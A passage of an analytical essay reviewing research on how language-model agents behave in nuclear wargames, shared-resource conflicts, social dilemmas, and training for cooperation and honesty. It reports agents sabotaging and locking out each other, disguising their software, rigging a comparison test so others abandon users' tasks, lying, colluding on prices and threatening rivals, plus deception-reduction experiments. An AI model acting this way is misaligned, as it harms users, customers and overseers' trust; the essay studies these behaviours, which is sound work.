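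The effect of Japanese is more surprising. Touchent's instructions never mentioned civilians or ethics, but in Japanese, Claude often brought up moral costs and the loss of millions of lives. In the English runs where Sonnet was far ahead, it launched in one of the 13 cases where its reasoning contained such words and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent chose the list of words after looking at the answers, and a model may produce moral language because it is already inclined to hold back, so this doesn't show that the words caused the restraint.

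To find out whether the launch rate depended more on the language of the prompt or of the reasoning, Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched in 80%, which wasn't significantly lower than 93%. The language of the reasoning therefore seems to matter more.

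Telling Sonnet to reason in Japanese is a less impressive safety measure than this comparison suggests, though. With no instruction about how to reason, Sonnet launched in only 40% of the English runs. Telling it to reason in Japanese left that rate about the same, while telling it to reason in English more than doubled it. The most striking result may be how much an apparently neutral instruction increased launches.

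Other languages had mixed effects. French also stopped Sonnet from launching when it was far ahead, but raised Gemini Pro's launch rate from 53% to 100%. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Translating a prompt may therefore not make an unfamiliar model safer.

### From games to military advice

As Payne says, nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has promised in some form that people will decide whether to use its nuclear weapons.

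Those commitments concern the final decision and don't prevent a language model from summarising the intelligence or drawing up the options that a leader chooses from. Payne reports that armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support, and in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) he expects it to enter combat decisions below the nuclear level soon.

Language models can give inconsistent advice even when they rarely recommend nuclear use. In Jensen and colleagues' study, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once could not tell that the model might have given different advice on another attempt. Consistency doesn't guarantee caution either, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro,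 also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

The speed of AI systems could weaken human control even where rules require that control. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, imagines rival governments whose AI systems exchange dozens of moves a day, while leaders hesitate to intervene because they can't keep up. In his experiments with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, even models that recognised the danger of escalation could be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and his scenario describes a possible future rather than any current military. The scenario illustrates Harris's fear that AI will speed up existing arms races.

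None of these experiments measured whether a military staff becomes more aggressive when it has an AI adviser. An officer might reject a reckless recommendation, or might accept it more readily because the adviser seems impartial. Testing this would require officers to work through the same crises with and without the adviser.

The experiments show how much could depend on the way a defence ministry chose its adviser. If it counted victories, it would pick Claude and reject GPT-5.2 based on Payne's games without deadlines, but do the reverse based on the games with deadlines. If it wanted crises to end without a nuclear strike, the best result in the tournament would be the 40-turn stalemate. A ministry that expects its rival to choose by victories may feel it has to do the same, even if both countries would be safer with the more restrained adviser.

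## Agents that share a codebase, a queue or a common resource

Payne's models were rivals by design, because every game had a winner. Most workplace agents will have no rival to defeat, but they may share a computer system, a queue or a budget with agents that have different goals. If they still come into conflict, contest scoring can't be the cause.

### Three agents and one program

In one test, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies had information about the others. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

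Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down each other's work, locked each other out of the system and disguised their own software as something harmless. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into force (one agent locks out the rest), passivity (all but one give up), truce and no settlement. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

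That figure understates how aggressive Mythos 5 was, because in some of those runs one agent won by force before reversing the lockout. Anthropic warns that capability is separate from consideration for other agents' goals. A more capable model can also lock out its rivals faster.

A truce between agents doesn't necessarily serve their users. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned what their users had asked for. In many of the other truces, the agents asked a human to step in, which seems better for everyone.

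The situation resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst result for both. Here, the equivalent of a crash would be an endless fight that left no working program in any language. The conflicting instructions created the contest. The instructions and set-up were the same for every model, so the differences between models must come from their training. Anthropic didn't run the experiment with people, but three engineers with contradictory orders, though they might argue, would probably ask their manager before sabotaging each other.

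Some of Claude's training had involved competition. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) describes how Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a competitive version of Vending-Bench. Anthropic attributed this to training Claude on business tasks and training it to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 still sabotaged the other agents in the rewriting experiment, so that training can't fully explain the sabotage.

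### A queue that nobody could use

In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. The ratio exaggerates the waste, since most requests were presumably repeats, and Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system would have handled with fewer requests. Still, asking more often helps an agent only while the others don't do the same.

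In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mention a similar case outside the laboratory. Programs collecting training data for language models flooded small code-hosting websites with traffic and took them down, though nobody intended an attack.

Anthropic blames the queue partly on the similarity between copies of a model. That similarity also helped the sellers collude in its pricing game. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same time, even though they could talk to each other.

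In principle, similarity should make cooperation easier. An agent that knows the others will do whatever it does can only choose between everyone asking rarely and everyone asking constantly. Models seem able to use this kind of reasoning. Za, Panos and Čuhel found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves. The agents in the queue either didn't think of this reasoning or didn't trust it.

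### The public-goods game

Economists study such problems with the public-goods game. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each and can put them into a common pot, which the organiser doubles and shares equally. If all four contribute everything, the pot grows from 40 to 80 and each player gets 20, compared with the 10 each keeps if nobody contributes.

The game is a four-player prisoner's dilemma, because a player who contributes 10 tokens adds 20 to the pot but gets only 5 back, whatever the others do. If three players contribute and the fourth doesn't, the three end up with 15 each and the free-rider with 25.

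In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model played a one-round version of this game 100 times, choosing to contribute everything or nothing.

| Company | Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
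| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same, with extended thinking | 93% |

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but the more o1 players a group had, the less the group earned. A firm comparing the two models within one mixed group would choose o1, but if every firm did so, they would all earn less than if they had all chosen GPT-4o.

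### Does deliberation make models selfish?

One explanation is that free-riding takes calculation and contributing doesn't. A model that answers at once may follow the many texts in which decent people share. If it works through the payoffs first, it finds that it would get back only 5 tokens for the 10 it contributes. Li and Shirado draw a parallel with an experiment by Rand and colleagues in which people who decided faster gave more, although psychologists still dispute what that result means.

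To test the idea on a single model, Li and Shirado made GPT-4o reason in steps before it answered. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in the published example, the last step is to "ensure self-interest". An instruction like that may reduce contributions regardless of how long the model reasons.

The comparison between companies' models has a different weakness, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in more than whether they reason. When the researchers turned on extended thinking in Claude 3.7 and changed nothing else, contributions fell by just six points.

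Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, also found that reasoning models gave less. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. Each copy could join a group whose members could reward or punish each other, or a group without sanctions. Meta's Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in an earlier experiment (18.3), while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, gave more when it reasoned more, averaging 9.3 tokens at its low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The 12.6 figure comes from a single run, so the increase may not be real, but the o3-mini results don't support the idea that more reasoning reduces giving.

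Results from newer models further weaken the idea that reasoning makes models less cooperative. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in about 39 to 40% of its choices with or without thinking, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% without thinking and 26.5% with it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that six recent models always defected in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned. The gap between reasoning and ordinary models in early 2025 seems to have mostly gone, in some cases because ordinary models now defect too.

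### Fishing a lake empty

Deliberation can also help when the damage comes from failing to look ahead. In 2024 Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, in which language models share a lake, a pasture or a river for up to 12 months. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules for the lake, which holds at most 100 units of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch. Whatever remains doubles, up to 100 units, but the stock collapses if it drops below 5.

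Five agents can catch 10 each a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If they take 12 each, the stock falls to 80 after one month and 40 after two, and they empty the lake in the third. Each agent catches 32 in total, when it could have caught 120 in a year. Even a selfish agent would do better to take only 10 if that led the others to do the same.

According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), all but a small fraction of the models in the 2024 study failed to sustain the fish stock, mostly because they did not reason about the long-term effects of their catch. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger commercial models did better. A competent strategic optimiser would have noticed that the fish were running out, so the models that failed were not too strategic.

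### When helping costs nothing

In the public-goods game and on the lake, an agent that shows restraint gives up some of its own gain. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested cooperation without that sacrifice. Ten copies of a model each needed pieces of information that other copies held. They could ask for and send pieces freely, kept whatever they sent, and had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

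Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked and always answered. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 65%, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%. The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the answers were automated, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. It reached only 15% when the requests were automated and it had to answer them.

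Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information although they gained nothing by it. The evidence for o3-mini is less convincing. In the ordinary game it sent nearly as many truthful answers as it received requests, but its result fell from 50% to 17% when an automatic system made the requests. A general tendency to withhold should have appeared in both cases. The automatic system asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have failed to keep up with the requests.

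Game theory predicts neither helping nor withholding here, because the sender's payoff is the same either way. If some models do withhold on purpose, they are treating a shared task as a contest, though neither the instructions nor the payoffs make it one. That is closer to what Amadae fears than free-riding for profit is. However, capability didn't predict cooperation across the eight models, so the problem doesn't appear to grow as models improve.

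### 25 models and 38 games

In the broadest comparison, Affonso had 25 models from seven companies play 38 standard games, most of them for ten rounds. The models played competitive games, such as auctions, in much the same way, all scoring between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness. But their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano didn't face the same opponents, though. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, once per combination, while the 16 others also played each other. Most of the cooperative models cooperate only with partners that do the same. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, so its overall rate depends heavily on its opponents. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time even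 after its opponent had cooperated. The difference between the two models is therefore real, but the exact ratio of their overall cooperation rates means little.

The same caution applies to trends over time. Affonso reports that OpenAI's models became steadily less cooperative, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. But Nano is smaller than Mini, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A firm that upgrades its agent may well change how much the agent cooperates with suppliers, but it is hard to predict whether it will cooperate more or less.

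The last round gives a better comparison with people because players no longer have any punishment to fear. People cooperate in about 10 to 20% of last rounds. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% and Gemini 3 Pro in none, although Gemini had cooperated more than half the time in earlier rounds. So some models are more ruthless than people and some are less, even at the same date and under the same rules. The shares that models demanded in negotiations had no clear link to how often they cooperated, so a cooperative model does not necessarily bargain softly.

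### What happens when a dilemma looks like game theory

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced abstract games with 1,535 stories about AI risks, such as one in which two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories to fit six types of game. In each story, two copies of the same model made one choice each, without communicating. The table gives averages for 15 models.

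| Game | What makes it difficult | Best total for the two players |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting always pays the individual | 47% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match, but on different options | 47% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperation pays only if the other cooperates | 57% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way | 77% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option | 80% |
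| No conflict | Nothing | 100% |

Overall, the models reached the best combined result in 61% of cases. Selfishness can't explain all the failures, since in the stag hunt both players do best by cooperating. The combined result includes only the two players, so a price-fixing deal would count as a success if the story left out the customers.

Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated in 2%. When the researchers kept the stories but added the payoffs as numbers, the share of best results in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models defected in about 91% of their prisoner's dilemma choices.

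This is some of the best support for Amadae's view that game theory changes how its users behave. The version with both story and numbers is the stronger evidence, because it kept the people at risk in the text and changed only the presentation. But while several GPT-5 models reacted strongly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted and Grok reacted in the opposite direction. Za and colleagues likewise found that model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be "rational".

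### Hundreds of agents and users who copy success

Willis and colleagues studied what might happen if people could choose their agents' attitudes. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies that were either selfish or concerned with the group, and then turn them into code. Because the code ran without further calls to the models, the researchers could simulate 512 users at once. After each set of games, users compared their earnings with another user's and tended to copy that user's model and attitude if they had earned less.

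The table shows the welfare of all players after many generations, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Contributing to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a natural resource | 91% | 15% |

In the large groups, selection by deployers left between 81% and 91% of users with selfish agents. In small groups, cooperative agents more often met only each other and did well enough for other users to copy them.

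The rules explain part of the difference. The public-goods game doubled contributions regardless of group size, so a contributor got back half of each token they put in when the group had four members, but only about 3% when it had 64. This gave members of the larger group a much stronger incentive to free-ride. Users also couldn't see who had defected, talk to each other or agree on penalties. Real users might also stay with an agent for reasons other than its earnings.

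### Rules that raised the group's results

Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of changing a dilemma that don't require anyone to be unselfish. Players could meet repeatedly, see a new partner's record, sign contracts about payments or let a mediator choose for them. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition worked much less well when partners kept changing.

In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract under which a lone defector transfers 2 to its partner. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

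A mediator can achieve this without payments. It announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate their decision to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone, which protects that player from exploitation. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and only 1 by defecting.

When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that shifted towards the higher-earning models, cooperation increased under these rules. Willis and colleagues had found that cooperation decreased in large groups without the rules. Copying success therefore seems to strengthen whatever behaviour the rules reward, which makes the rules more important than how cooperative the agents are on average.

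Cobben and colleagues tried similar changes by describing them in the prompt. A mediator that recommended an action to each player raised the share of best results by 31 percentage points across six models, but binding contracts raised it by only 3. These contracts fixed players' actions, whereas those in *CoopEval* arranged payments, which may explain the difference in results. In the game of chicken, contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%, as models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve. Letting the players exchange messages raised it to 26%.

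Sanctions had mixed results in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment. The most generous models nearly always joined the group that allowed sanctions, but every model preferred rewards, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. A reward moves one token from one player to another, so the group's total stays the same, while a punishment removes four tokens from the two players combined. However, rewards may not deter a determined free-rider.

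*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tests a version of GovSim in which agents can also write the rules, voting on laws and penalties. This raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when the lake couldn't feed everyone. In that case, the agents drafted laws that would have saved the group by expelling a member, then voted against them. People might hesitate over such a law too, and I wouldn't count the refusal as a simple failure to cooperate.

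A 10% bonus for sharing greatly improved results for the agents that withheld free information. Explicit instructions about when to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the output of the models that had struggled with the task itself. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on how to use something like the job queue. Anderson points out that measures against conflict can encourage collusion. A forum that lets agents take turns in a queue would also let sellers agree on a minimum price, as Anthropic's agents did.

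## Agents trained to cooperate

Contracts, mediators and fines change the game but leave the agents as selfish as before. A developer could instead change the agent's goals. This section first considers whose interests an agent would have to weigh, and how heavily, and then how developers train agents to do this.

### How much a seller would have to care

Suppose each of the two shops now values a pound of its rival's profit at *w* pounds of its own. Seller A's payoffs, originally 10 and 0 for a high price and 18 and 4 for a low one, become:

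| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 10 + 10*w* | 18*w* |
| **A prices low** | 18 | 4 + 4*w* |

If B prices high, A does at least as well by pricing high too when 10 + 10*w* ≥ 18, so *w* must be at least 0.8. If B prices low, A does at least as well by pricing high when 18*w* ≥ 4 + 4*w*, so *w* must be at least about 0.29. Whatever B does, A's best choice is therefore to price high if *w* is at least 0.8 and to price low if *w* is below about 0.29.

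Between those values, each seller prefers to do the opposite of the other. With a *w* of 0.5, A gets 18 for undercutting a high price and 15 for matching it, but 9 for staying high against a low price and 6 for matching that. This is the game of chicken again. In its stable outcomes, one seller undercuts and takes all the profit while the other keeps its price high. Moderate concern for the other seller can therefore produce a more unequal result than selfishness, under which both would earn 4.

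The concern also has to be mutual. If A's *w* is 0.9 but B cares only about itself, A keeps its price high, B undercuts it every week, and A earns nothing. Real models may have a similar weakness. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which ethical constraints encouraged models to cooperate but may have made them easier for selfish agents to exploit.

### Cooperating if the other does

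In the podcast, Amadae suggests a more cautious remedy: asking yourself whether you would cooperate if the other person already had. If you would, you are trustworthy, but you still have no obligation to cooperate with someone who defects.

In the table, this amounts to a penalty *c* that a seller incurs only when it undercuts a rival that priced high. Undercutting is then worth 18 − *c*, so if *c* is above 8 the dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which the outcome is stable if both sellers price high or both price low.

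Which of the two they reach depends on what they expect. If A thinks that B will price high with probability *q*, pricing high is worthwhile when

10*q* ≥ (18 − *c*)*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or *q* ≥ 4/(*c* − 4).

If the penalty for undercutting is 10, A will price high only when it is at least two-thirds sure that B will too. If the penalty is 20, a one-in-four chance is enough. A larger penalty reduces the confidence each seller needs in the other, but two perfectly trustworthy sellers will still both price low if each suspects the other will.

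Researchers can ask a language model Amadae's question almost literally by letting one player in a prisoner's dilemma move first and telling the second what the first did. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with two retrained versions of GPT-4o. To create them, they solved a small set of games for a purely selfish player and for a "moral" one, which gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does, and trained one copy of the model on each set of solutions.

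After the first player cooperated, the moral version cooperated 89% of the time and the selfish version never did. After the first player defected, the moral version cooperated 6% of the time. This pattern is very close to Amadae's rule. Most of the exceptions came from one of the six sets of payoffs, the only one in which betraying a cooperator raised the players' combined total. The model therefore seems to have responded to the payoffs as well as to the first player's move.

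The selfish version always cooperated when it moved first, even though it predicted that its partner would reciprocate only about half the time. Lu and colleagues suspect the cause was too many training examples in which cooperating first was the right answer.

### Whose welfare counts

Two sellers that value each other's profits can act like a cartel. Once *w* is above 0.8, both set high prices and earn 10 each, without an agreement or threat of punishment. A cost of betrayal can have the same result. Customers pay higher prices, and competition authorities would find even less evidence of wrongdoing than they do with ordinary pricing software.

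Suppose the customers gain 10 in total when both prices are high, 20 when one is low and 32 when both are, because more people can afford to buy. An agent that weighs everyone equally now compares these totals:

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 20 + 10 = 30 | 18 + 20 = 38 |
| **A prices low** | 18 + 20 = 38 | 8 + 32 = 40 |

The benevolent seller prices low whatever its rival does, just like the selfish seller in the original table, so nobody could tell from its prices which kind it was. A prosocial objective is therefore incomplete until it specifies whose welfare counts.

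Trivedi and colleagues avoid the problem by defining cooperation as the process by which a whole society selects good arrangements and avoids harmful ones. Cooperation in this sense can include competition between individuals, so two shops that undercut each other may be part of a cooperative society, but a cartel probably isn't.

Lu and colleagues also had their models set prices for two competing sellers, which the models had not been trained to do. With instructions that encouraged high prices, the original GPT-4o came close to the monopoly price and the selfish version charged somewhat less. The moral version charged the least, though still more than the competitive price. With instructions that emphasised competition, the selfish version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged significantly less than that.

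This benefits customers, but the moral rule doesn't easily explain it. If each seller chose the price that would be best if both charged it, both should choose the high price, which gives them 10 each instead of 4. Perhaps the training made the model less likely to take advantage of people in general. If so, customers benefited by luck, because the training games didn't take their welfare into account. A firm might also not keep an agent that charges less than competition requires.

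### Making "you" and "I" more alike

The podcast's hosts favour a different method, called self-other overlap. The Center for Humane Technology describes it as training an AI so that it cannot distinguish "I" from "you". The idea comes from neuroscience, where some researchers explain empathy by an overlap in how the brain represents one's own experiences and other people's.

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to create such an overlap in three language models. As a model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use.

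1. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in who is involved. One says that *you* intend to steal an item and asks which room you would recommend to *yourself*. The other says the same about a burglar called Bob.
2. The model reads both, and the researchers record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. They calculate the average squared difference between the two lists, (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)², where *a* comes from the prompt about the model and *b* from the one about Bob.
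4. They adjust the model slightly to make the difference smaller, and repeat.

The model is never rewarded for honest answers. In the main test, the model's goal is to steal an expensive object and keep Bob from stealing it. Bob asks which room the expensive object is in, and sending him to the room with a cheap object counts as deception. The training prompts weren't written for the "Treasure Hunt" and "Escape Room" scenarios.

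| | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| With a request to be honest instead | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure Hunt, before and after | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |
| Escape Room, before and after | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
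| General ability (MT-Bench, out of 10), before and after | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |

The training worked, whereas simply asking the models to be honest had no effect, and the two larger models lost at most about half a point of general ability. The effect carried over to the new scenarios in those models, but hardly at all in Mistral's treasure hunt. However, the new scenarios resemble the old ones, since both involve a rival called Bob and something worth hiding from him. The models may have learned little more than to name the valuable object's location when asked.

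The podcast's description goes beyond what the experiment showed. Carauleanu and colleagues wanted the models to keep useful distinctions between themselves and others, so they also asked the models where Bob would think an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. After training, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time.

It is less certain that the overlap caused the honesty. After training, the average difference across one type of layer had fallen in two of the three models but was unchanged in Gemma. The researchers then looked at another type of layer in Gemma and found a reduction. The change may well have happened there, but this is weaker evidence because they chose the measure after seeing the first result.

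A second experiment separates the effect of the training method from that of the incentives more cleanly. Two small agents moved around a simulated space with two landmarks, one of which was the goal. One agent's input showed which landmark that was, and it earned a reward for luring the other agent to the wrong one. Carauleanu and colleagues kept this reward while training the agent for overlap, and its behaviour still became much closer to that of an agent that had never been rewarded for deception.

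Bob is a burglar, so honesty towards him helps him steal. The experiment doesn't measure the effect on the expensive object's owner, just as the two friendly sellers didn't consider the effect on their customers. An assistant with more overlap might be more considerate towards whoever it is talking to but not towards anyone else.

When the hosts raised the method, Amadae called it a bit of an experiment and worried that language might remain a means of control even if the barrier between "I" and "you" dissolved. These tests can't settle that, since the language models only had to choose a room or a similar hiding place. Carauleanu and colleagues didn't try the method on a deployed agent. They acknowledge that their scenarios were simple, and propose testing models that hide their intentions over a long period.

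### Rewards for acting morally

A more direct approach is to reward the model for moral behaviour during training. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant et al., 2024) does this with a reward formula that states the model's values explicitly, whereas training on people's ratings leaves them implicit.

The training uses reinforcement learning on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a moral reward for each move. The reward follows either utilitarian ethics, which judges an act by its consequences, or deontological ethics, which judges it by whether it breaks a rule. For the two shops, a utilitarian reward could be the sum of both profits, which is the same as setting *w* to 1. A deontological reward could be a fixed penalty for undercutting a seller that had just priced high, which is the cost of betrayal *c*.

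The method also trained selfish play out of a model that had already learned it. This could help repair agents that misbehave after release, but only someone with access to the model's weights can do it. A shop that rents a model from a large company usually doesn't have that access.

Tennant and co-authors then tested the models on four other simple games. The deontological training carried over better than the utilitarian training, according to the summary of *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* on Tennant's website. One possible reason is that a rule about how to treat a cooperator applies unchanged in a new game, whereas a model has to work out the best total again from the new payoffs.

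*MoralReason* (2025) found the opposite order in written moral dilemmas. After reinforcement learning, one model's score for utilitarian reasoning in unfamiliar scenarios rose from 0.21 to 0.96, and another model's score for deontological reasoning rose from 0.21 to 0.66. Training for virtue ethics, which is based on what a person of good character would do, was much less successful. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't really conflict, but they give little support to the idea that one kind of morality always transfers better.

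Both show that the effect can extend beyond the training examples. But a new payoff table or dilemma is still very different from running a shop, where the agent has to notice for itself that a decision affects somebody. These rewards, like the payoff table, leave out everyone who isn't playing, so a model trained to maximise the sum of two players' points will learn to ignore them.

### Anticipating how the other agent learns

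Some researchers keep the agent's objective selfish but change how it learns. When two ordinary learning programs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, and they often end up defecting. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues proposed that an agent should consider how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings that determine how the two agents play, and *V*₁ the first agent's expected total reward. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise

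*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂).

A learning-aware agent instead tries to raise

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the other agent will make after their next games, and depends on θ₁. If shop A undercuts B today, B learns that a high price doesn't pay. An ordinary learner ignores this lesson, while a learning-aware one counts it as a cost.

To calculate Δθ₂, the agent must assume how its rival learns, and that assumption is wrong if the rival is also learning-aware. Other methods, including some from 2025, let an agent discover its influence on a rival by watching the rival through many rounds of learning, but they usually need one agent to learn slowly and the other fast.

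*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans and colleagues, 2024) found that a learning-aware agent starts by extorting an ordinary learner. Suppose shop A prices high two weeks in three and undercuts shop B in the third, as long as B always prices high. If B ever prices low, A prices low from then on. B averages 6.7 a week by going along with this and would get 4 by resisting, so it learns to go along, and A averages 12.7.

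When two learning-aware agents met, they put pressure on each other, which moved both towards cooperation. But agents that had trained only with other learning-aware agents didn't learn to cooperate. They also needed to train with ordinary learners, because the chance to extort those learners gave them a reason to move away from constant defection.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) achieved the same result without an explicit model of how the opponent learns. Their agents were small neural networks that saw all the previous rounds of a 100-round game. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen habits. It wasn't told which kind it was facing, so it had to work out its opponent's habits during the game and adapt.

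These agents learned to cooperate with each other. They defected against each other when Weis and colleagues either removed the simple programs or told the agents who their opponents were. The researchers then built up the process in stages.

1. An agent trained only against the simple programs learned to find the best response to each one within a game.
2. The researchers froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its readiness to adapt.
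3. Two of these extorting agents then trained against each other and became cooperative.

The results were similar across ten repetitions, and each stage supports the explanation. The agents have to become exploitable and then exploitative before they cooperate. As with the Q-learning sellers, a purely selfish objective didn't lead to constant defection.

Weis and colleagues tested only the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so they don't show whether the agents would also cooperate in other tasks. They expect the method to scale because large language models already adapt to what they read and learn from varied examples. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the networks in the experiment were tiny by comparison. If the method works in a market, two selfish pricing agents trained this way might learn to collude more reliably than Q-learning programs do.

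### Do cooperators survive?

Successfully training agents to cooperate is of little use if firms soon replace them. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, simulated this kind of selection with models that had not been specially trained to cooperate. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each.

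Most tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. In each round of a match, both players earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 point if they defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 points and the other earned nothing. After each of five phases, strategies that had scored above average gained copies and those below average lost them. The tournaments differed mainly in the chance that a match would end after any given round.

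The table covers the newer pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Both are now old.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI cooperated | Gemini copies at the end | OpenAI copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 10%, with a random player added each phase | 84% | 87% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

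When matches were likely to be long, cooperating did the OpenAI model little harm and once helped it to spread. When most matches lasted a single round, it cooperated even more and died out. One of its explanations mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end but still favoured cooperating, to try to build trust.

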